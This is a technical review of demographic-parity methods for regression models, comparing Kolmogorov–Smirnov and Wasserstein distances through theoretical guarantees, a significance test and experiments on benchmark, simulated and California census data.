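The fairness guarantee requires only that the developer know each person's group, and that the sample and the new people be independent draws from the same distribution within each group. It would hold even if the base model produced random numbers, but it can fail if the population changes after calibration.

Chzhen and colleagues need two further assumptions to show that the predictions are also close to the best fair ones. First, the base model's error must shrink at a known rate, and large errors must be exponentially rare. Second, the density of the best unrestricted predictions within each group must lie between two positive constants.

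The upper constant is the familiar density ceiling, used here to protect accuracy. If many people have almost the same score, a small error in the base model can change a person's rank a lot. The lower constant keeps scores from being too sparse, since a small error in rank can then change the prediction a lot. Chzhen and colleagues consider the upper bound necessary for their result, but think a weaker condition could replace the lower one.

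Under these assumptions, the average absolute difference from the best fair predictor is at most a constant times the largest of three errors: the base model's error, the error in the groups' score distributions and the error in their population shares. The last two shrink like one over the square root of the sample size. With plenty of data from each group, the base model is usually the main source of error.

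### A zero gap on calibration data

Wang and colleagues' method also learns its correction from a calibration sample. With a tolerance of zero, it can make the groups' adjusted quantile curves identical on that sample, but the distribution of predictions for new people will still differ between groups.

The remaining gap comes from the estimated ranks. If group A's calibration sample happens to contain too few people with high scores, new members of group A will rank too high on average, and the shared curve will make their predictions too high. In the running example, with exact parity on 1,000 calibration scores per group, the average distances in the population are about 0.039 for KS and 0.008 for W1. If an auditor checks the model on 1,000 new people per group, the test sample adds error and the average measured KS distance rises to about 0.055.

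We can bound the effect for a positive tolerance too. Let δ_A and δ_B be the largest errors of the two calibration staircases. If the base scores have no ties, each group's new predictions are within a KS distance δ of the distribution that its adjusted curve describes. A limit of ε on W1 during calibration therefore guarantees, for new people,

W1 ≤ ε + L · (δ_A + δ_B)

With 1,000 calibration scores per group, the DKW inequality limits the last term to 0.094 · L with 95% confidence. Like the guarantee of Chzhen and colleagues, this bound does not depend on the accuracy of the base model.

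The other Wasserstein limits transfer less well. W2 is at most L · √KS, so the same argument bounds the excess over a W2 limit at order n^(−1/4). A W∞ limit may not transfer at all. Suppose both groups' adjusted curves jump from 0.2 to 0.8 at rank 0.5. If 51% of group A and 50% of group B end up below the jump, W∞ is 0.6. If the curves have no steep sections, small errors in rank cause only small errors in W2 and W∞.

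Wang and colleagues also prove how quickly their adjusted curves approach the best ones. If ρ is the base model's root-mean-square error and n is the size of the calibration sample, the curves' average squared error shrinks like

ρ² + 1/n

This requires upper and lower limits on the densities, and a known expected loss that is sufficiently curved, as squared error is. Ignoring constants, a base model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 contributes more than the calibration sample once n exceeds 400. The paper proves convergence for individual predictions, which also depend on estimated ranks, but gives no rate.

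### How fast any fair method can learn

*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) shows that, under certain conditions, training a fair model from scratch cannot make the error shrink at a faster rate as the sample grows than correcting an ordinary model can.

The result concerns the *minimax error*, which is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over a given class of data distributions. For fair regression, this is the average squared distance from the best predictor with exact parity. Fukuchi proves that

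ordinary error ≤ fair error ≤ constant × (ordinary error + map error)

The ordinary error is the minimax error without a fairness constraint. The map error comes from learning the functions that turn each group's original scores into fair ones. This error shrinks at the rate (n/ln n)^(−α/(α+β)), where α measures how well simple functions approximate these maps and β measures how quickly the number of candidate functions grows. For maps with γ derivatives in a suitable average sense, the rate is roughly n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)), or n^(−2/3) when γ is 1.

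With many input features, the error of ordinary regression often shrinks more slowly than this. The first term then dominates, and the fair error shrinks at the same rate as the ordinary error. Fukuchi's method achieves the upper bound by training the best ordinary model on half the data and learning the maps on the other half. The maps' slopes must lie between two positive limits, and the scores must satisfy a condition that replaces the density bounds of Chzhen and colleagues. The optimisation that finds the maps may also be difficult in practice.

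The accuracy bound of Chzhen and colleagues is for absolute error, while the newer bound is for squared error. Fukuchi notes that the older bound cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/2), whereas the newer one can. But taking the square root of the newer bound gives a map error that shrinks like n^(−γ/(2γ+1)), which is always slower than n^(−1/2). The newer result covers more situations, but the comparison of rates doesn't show that it is faster.

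Its fairness guarantee is also weaker. Fukuchi requires only that a method approach exact parity as the samples grow without limit, and bounds the remaining unfairness in W2. With γ = 1, this bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. If the predictions also had bounded density, converting the bound to KS would give n^(−2/9), compared with n^(−1/2) for the rank-based method's direct guarantee. The rank-based method is therefore more useful to a developer who must document parity with a limited sample.

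### A test that uses a Wasserstein distance

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, propose a significance test for fairness. In its main application, the null hypothesis is that the groups have the same average prediction. Despite its name, the test does not assess whether the W1 distance between the groups' predictions is zero.

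The test measures how far we would have to move the data to make the averages equal. We may change people's features but not their groups, and the statistic T is the smallest squared Wasserstein distance between the original data and data that meet the condition. For a linear model with coefficient vector ρ, the paper's formula simplifies to

T = p_A p_B · (difference in average predictions)² / ‖ρ‖²

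A model with large coefficients needs only small changes in the features to close the gap, which is why T is divided by ‖ρ‖². Under the null hypothesis, N · T approaches a constant θ times a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, where N is the total sample size. If we substitute the value of θ from the general theorem, ‖ρ‖² cancels and N · T/θ becomes

(difference in average predictions)² / (variance in A/n_A + variance in B/n_B)

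This is the square of the usual statistic for comparing two means, so for linear models the test is equivalent to that familiar one in large samples. The paper also gives a simplified estimate of θ for this case, which uses squared predictions instead of squared deviations from their mean. When predictions average well above zero, this estimate is too large, so the test rejects less often than it should.

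Li and colleagues compared their test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see what differences chance would produce. They used linear models and samples of 40 to 160 people, with 100 repetitions per setting. Their test detected unfair models more often (it had more power) once the sample exceeded 90 people. The permutation test did slightly better when the difference between the groups was small. Their test almost always had higher specificity, the share of fair models that a test correctly passes. However, if the true specificity is 95%, an estimate from 100 repetitions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences in specificity could be due to chance.

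A statistically significant difference can be small. Li and colleagues tested models that predict Portuguese students' final grades, on a scale from 0 to 20. For grades in Portuguese, a linear model's average prediction was 0.38 points higher for female students, with a p-value of 0.02. The average prediction from lasso regression, which shrinks a linear model's coefficients, was only 0.07 points higher for male students, but the p-value was 0.01.

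A test of equal means can also miss a large disparity. In the earlier example, the two groups both averaged 0.5 but had a KS distance of 0.4. The null hypothesis is true there, so a correctly calibrated 5% test would flag the model only about 5% of the time, however large the sample. With 1,000 people per group, a KS test with the 0.061 threshold would detect the disparity almost every time.

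## Experiments on simulated, benchmark and census data

Proofs and constructed examples show how the two distances can behave in the worst case, while experiments can show which cases arise with trained models and how much a limit reduces accuracy. Four studies address these questions most directly, three from 2019 to 2022 and one published by Wang and colleagues in October 2026.

| Study | Distance limited or penalised | Distance reported | Size of test set |
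|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues (2019) | KS from the population, at 40 cut-offs | The same | 997 to 24,421 |
| Zhao (2021) | W1 between learned features | KS between predictions | About 365 |
| Rychener and colleagues (2022) | Squared L2 between CDFs | KS between predictions | 99 to 499 for regression |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | W1, W2 or W∞ between predictions | The same | 600 to about 62,000 |

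None of the four trains a model under both a KS and a Wasserstein limit, or reports KS, W1 and an estimate of the density for the same model. Without all three numbers, we cannot tell how close a trained model comes to the bound KS ≤ √(2 · C · W1).

### From a Wasserstein penalty to a smaller KS distance

Zhao came closest to testing the link, by penalising one distance and measuring the other. A small neural network predicts the undergraduate grade averages of 1,823 law students, split by gender. A second network, the adversary, estimates the W1 distance between the two groups' features in the first network's last hidden layer. Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times this estimate. Zhao trained each version five times and reported the averages.

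| Penalty weight τ | Error | KS | Difference between the groups' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.034 | 0.296 ± 0.044 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.222 ± 0.037 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.116 ± 0.032 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.084 ± 0.073 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.048 ± 0.059 | 0.006 |

The strongest penalty reduced the KS distance by 84% and hardly changed the error. This is consistent with the guarantee that a small W1 distance between predictions implies a small KS distance. The result does not show how tight the guarantee is, because Zhao reports neither the W1 distance between the predictions nor their density.

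Zhao limits the adversary's slope by clipping its weights to a fixed range. In the table's four penalised versions, the clipping value rose with the penalty weight τ, and both were set to 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. Looser clipping allows a steeper adversary, which exaggerates the distance between the groups. The effective penalty therefore rose much faster than τ, so the table does not isolate the effect of τ on the KS distance.

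Clipping may also explain why the error was lowest at τ = 1. Zhao clips the predictor's weights too, and suggests that this made the model generalise better. If so, the unpenalised network is a weak baseline. The error under the strongest penalty was about a sixth higher than the lowest error in the table, 0.030.

### Sampling noise in small test sets

Zhao used 20% of the records for testing, or about 365 students, with roughly 165 in one group and 200 in the other. For samples of this size, the 5% threshold for the KS distance is about 0.14, a calculation that is not in the paper. The distances of 0.296 and 0.222 are too large to be chance, so the penalty did reduce a real disparity. The other three averages are below the threshold, and a single test with any of those results could not rule out exact parity or show that the population distance is small. If the sample distance were 0.048,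 the 95% upper limit for the population distance would be about 0.18.

The smallest average is also lower than we would expect under exact parity. If everyone has a different prediction and the groups' distributions are identical, samples of this size have an average KS distance of about 0.09. If the ±0.059 is a standard deviation, at least one of the five runs must have had a distance of about 0.02 or less. With no tied predictions, a distance that small would almost never occur in a test set of 365, and less than 1% of the time even in the full dataset.

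The most likely explanation is that the network gave many students exactly the same prediction, since ties leave less room for chance differences between samples. Those shared predictions would be atoms, so the density would have no upper bound. The fall in the KS distance would still be real, but the inequality could not explain it without such a bound.

Two of the three regression datasets in Rychener and colleagues' study also have small test sets. These datasets contain the final grades of students at two Portuguese schools, 395 in mathematics and 649 in Portuguese, with gender as the protected characteristic. Each test set is a quarter of its dataset, or about 99 students for mathematics and 162 for Portuguese.

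| Dataset | Average KS expected under exact parity | 5% threshold | KS distances plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics grades | 0.17 | 0.27 | About 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Portuguese grades | 0.13 | 0.21 | About 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Crime rates | 0.08 | 0.12 | About 0.1 to 0.5 |

The first two columns of numbers are calculations for groups of equal size, not results from the paper. For the grades, a single test could not distinguish any of the plotted distances from exact parity. The plotted values are more informative than a single run because they are averages over ten, and they suggest that the penalty had only a small disparity to remove, although averaging does not correct the upward bias of a sample distance. The crime data are a much better test because the distances there start far above the noise and fall close to it.

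Agarwal and colleagues used larger test sets and plotted 95% confidence intervals for the largest gap in pass rates, so readers can see which differences might be due to chance.

### The cost in accuracy on benchmark data

Agarwal and colleagues tested their KS limit on three prediction tasks:

- the grade averages of 20,649 law students, with white and non-white students as the groups
- the rate of violent crime in 1,994 US communities, grouped by whether most residents are white
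- the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year, from 48,842 records in the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected characteristic

They also drew a sample of 2,000 records from each of the two larger datasets, and used half of every dataset for testing. The models were linear or ensembles of decision trees. The trees overfitted the smaller datasets and appear only in the results for the larger ones.

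The method greatly reduced the largest gap with little effect on the loss, except on the crime data, where the loss rose more. Agarwal and colleagues suggest checking the quality of each group's data when the trade-off is this steep. Within statistical uncertainty, their method did at least as well on the grade and crime data as an earlier one that only removes the correlation between predictions and group.

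On the Adult data, a simpler method designed for classification achieved a slightly better combination of loss and KS distance, even though it enforces parity at only one cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues think this suggests that their faster training shortcuts could be improved. Another possible reason is that the groups' scores differed mainly by a shift, in which case closing the gap at one cut-off would also close most of it at the others. The earlier examples show that this doesn't always hold.

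Rychener and colleagues trained models with their squared L2 penalty and compared them with two methods by Berk and colleagues (2017), which fit linear models by convex optimisation. They varied the penalty weight over 50 values and summarised each method in one score. They found the highest R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains) that the method reached at or below each KS distance from 0 to 1, then averaged these values over all distances.

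| Dataset | Berk and colleagues, individual version | Berk and colleagues, group version | L2 penalty, linear model | L2 penalty, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics grades | 0.53 (1.5 s) | 0.43 (0.2 s) | 0.62 (4.1 s) | 0.63 (4.7 s) |
| Portuguese grades | 0.68 (4.7 s) | 0.64 (1.1 s) | 0.73 (6.1 s) | 0.70 (7.1 s) |
| Crime rates | 0.36 (710 s) | 0.50 (168 s) | 0.52 (11 s) | 0.54 (17 s) |

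The L2 penalty had the higher scores on all three datasets. The paper also says that the penalty was at least ten times faster than both alternatives, but the training times in brackets show this only for the crime data, and on the grade data it was slower than both.

The score mostly measures accuracy. In the grade experiments, no plotted KS distance was much above 0.2, so over the remaining 80% of the scale the score depends only on the method's best R². On the crime data, the same is true of about half the scale. A method that fitted the data better could therefore get the best score without reducing the disparity.

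In their classification experiments, Rychener and colleagues also compared the L2 penalty with one by Oneto and colleagues that uses the *Sinkhorn divergence*, a smoothed variant of the Wasserstein distance. They used both penalties to train neural networks of the same design and again measured unfairness by the KS distance.

| Task | Score, Sinkhorn | Score, L2 | Time, Sinkhorn | Time, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
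| Heroin use | 0.83 | 0.82 | 416 s | 7 s |
| High-crime communities | 0.79 | 0.83 | 217 s | 8 s |
| Reoffending | 0.67 | 0.66 | 2,299 s | 10 s |

The scores are similar on two of the tasks, but the Sinkhorn method took 26 to 230 times as long as the L2 method and ran out of memory on the Adult data. Much of the difference arises because the Sinkhorn method computed every gradient from the whole training set, while the L2 method used small batches. These results support the L2 penalty as a practical choice, but they do not show that a Wasserstein-type penalty controls the KS distance less well.

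### Two simulations with almost the same KS distance

Wang and colleagues simulated datasets of 2,000 people in two equally large groups, with five correlated features per person. In the first design, outcomes are 2 points higher on average in group B. The second design adds another 3 points for members of group B whose first feature is above 1, about 16% of them. They fitted a random forest for each group on 40% of the data, learned the fairness adjustment on 30% and tested it on the remaining 30%. They repeated this 50 times.

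The paper reports only Wasserstein distances, but we can calculate both distances for the best possible predictions from the formulas that generate the data.

| Design | W1 | KS |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the whole group | 2.00 | 0.270 |
| The same shift, plus 3 points for 16% of group B | 2.48 | 0.275 |

The extra points raise W1 by 24% but the KS distance by only about 2%, because the gap in pass rates is largest at a cut-off of about 2 and most people who receive the extra points were already above it. A lender with a cut-off near 2 would see almost no difference between the designs, but if the predictions were salaries, the second design would be clearly more unequal.

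The first design also shows how loose the density inequality can be. The density never exceeds 0.139, so the two-density bound allows a KS distance of up to 0.53, about twice the true value. Limiting W2 to half its original value reduces W1 to 1 and the KS distance to 0.137. The KS distance also halves, while the bound falls only by a factor of √2, because the groups differ by an almost constant shift.

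In the experiments, Wang and colleagues set each tolerance as a fraction of the original distance in the calibration sample. With the tolerance at half, the results on new people were:

| Limit | First design: squared error | First design: distance | Second design: squared error | Second design: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1.555 | 1.02 | 1.716 | 1.27 |
| W2 | 1.549 | 1.07 | 1.752 | 1.38 |
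| W∞ | 1.386 | 2.46 | 1.419 | 3.80 |

Each row uses a different distance measure, so distances cannot be compared across rows. The W∞ rule has the lowest error because halving the largest gap is a weaker requirement here. In one dataset from the second design, the rule left about 62% of ranks unchanged.

For the W2 limit in the first design, removing almost half of the distance added about a quarter of the error that exact parity adds. This agrees with the squared-error formula.

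Another simulation suggests that limits on W∞ distance hold less well for new people. It used yes/no outcomes for 4,000 people and adjusted the log-odds that a logistic regression predicted. With a tolerance of zero, the adjusted curves were identical in the calibration sample, but the W∞ distance in the test sample was 0.32, or 17% of the original 1.93. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.2%. With a tolerance of 1.11, the test distance was 1.26 and accuracy was 74.6%. The simulation used a single dataset, so we do not know how much these numbers would vary between datasets.

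### Income predictions in California

Wang and colleagues then used 207,019 records of working adults in California from the 2018 American Community Survey. A model of 200 boosted decision trees predicted the logarithm of each person's income from nine characteristics, including age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The model did not use race, but the fairness adjustment did.

The first analysis compared White and non-White adults. Before any adjustment, the model had an R² of 0.582 and a W1 distance of 0.187 between the two groups' predictions on new people. The model predicts the logarithm of income, so predicted incomes at the same rank in the two groups differed by about 20% on average. Enforcing exact parity in the calibration sample reduced the distance on new people by more than 90%, which left an average difference in predicted income of less than 2%. R² fell by 0.0078,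 or 1.3% of its original value.

With a tolerance of about half the original distance, the distance on new people also roughly halved. At that tolerance, the W1 rule recovered 61.6% of the R² that exact parity had lost, and the W2 rule recovered 61.4%. The two rules had almost the same accuracy at every other tolerance.

The original W2 distance was 0.190, barely more than the W1 distance of 0.187. A root-mean-square gap can be this close to the average gap only if the gap is similar at most ranks, and soft-thresholding (the W1 rule) and uniform shrinkage (the W2 rule) have almost the same effect on nearly equal gaps. This may explain the result. It is little evidence of how the rules compare on data where the disparity is mostly in one tail.

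The recovery is smaller than the roughly 73% that the squared-error formula predicts at this tolerance. One reason is that when an adjustment is active, the method replaces each prediction with a value looked up by estimated rank, which can reduce accuracy somewhat even if the curves hardly change. At the loosest tolerance that still required an adjustment, R² was 0.0008 below the original, about a tenth of the R² lost under full parity. Another possible reason is that the formula assumes a base model that makes the best use of race, while this one does not use race at all. If this model's errors differ by race, even a small step towards parity can add noticeable error.

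The test set of about 62,000 people was large enough to measure the KS distance, which is the largest gap in pass rates at any cut-off, to within about one percentage point. But the paper reports only Wasserstein distances, so we do not know this gap before or after the adjustment. The gaps between the groups' predictions are nearly equal at most ranks, which makes a mild relationship between the two distances plausible. A few large gaps where many predictions are close together could still affect pass rates at some cut-off.

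The results also describe this sample, not the population of California, because Wang and colleagues did not apply the survey's weights. They entered categories such as occupation and marital status as numerical codes, which may have made the base model less accurate. They also used only one random split, so small differences, such as that between 61.6% and 61.4%, are hard to interpret.

### Three groups

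With three groups, a limit on the distance between every pair can affect some groups much more than others. Wang and colleagues first simulated 3,000 people in groups that made up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population. Average outcomes were 1, 3 and 5 respectively, so the smallest group had the lowest predictions and the largest had the highest.

The W2 tolerance was half the largest original distance, which was about 4. If each group's predictions only shift, the lowest and highest groups must end up 2 points apart, and the optimal adjustment moves them in inverse proportion to their sizes. The smallest group rises by 1.43 points, the largest falls by 0.57, and the middle group does not move. In the experiment, the smallest and largest groups moved by 1.58 and 0.54 points.

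The squared error on new people was 3.67 with exact parity, 1.78 at half the distance and 1.14 at the loosest tolerance. Relaxing exact parity to half the distance therefore gave 75% of the reduction in error that the loosest tolerance gave.

The three-group analysis of the Californian data covered 172,850 White, Black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three quarters of the calibration sample, but the largest distance on new people was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. An auditor who compared each group only with White adults would miss this distance.

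Exact parity in the calibration sample reduced the largest W2 distance on new people from 0.279 to 0.082 and lowered R² by 0.0099. This was a 71% reduction in distance, compared with more than 90% for two groups. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining distance to the estimated ranks, which are less precise for smaller groups. Sudden jumps in the three-group curves can also increase this distance. R² did not always rise as the tolerance loosened, so Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the tolerance on separate validation data.

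### Benchmarks and changing populations

The older studies' results are not directly comparable, even where they appear to share datasets. Zhao's law-school data have 1,823 records grouped by gender, while the version used by Agarwal et al. has 20,649 records grouped by race. Agarwal et al. and Rychener et al. both predicted crime in the same 1,994 communities, but Agarwal et al. grouped them by whether most residents were white, and Rychener et al. by whether the percentage of Black residents was above the median. Because each record in the crime data describes a community, parity between the groups does not guarantee equal treatment of individual residents.

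In all the experiments on real data, the test records came from the same dataset as the training records. A lender's future applicants may differ from past ones, so a model that met its tolerance last year may not meet it now. None of the four studies followed a deployed system or measured the decisions people made with its predictions.

Rychener and colleagues gave their model examples one at a time and simulated a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome after 2,000 examples. They compared a W1 penalty with a squared L2 penalty, using batches of at least 4 or at least 50 examples.

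With the W1 penalty, the model learned quickly at first when batches were small, but after the change its error levelled off at a higher value than with large batches. Learning was slower with large batches. There was no such trade-off with the L2 penalty, whose gradient estimates are unbiased, and the model learned quickly and well with batches of 4. The experiment had only five repetitions. It reported prediction error but no KS distance, so it does not show whether either model remained fair after the change.
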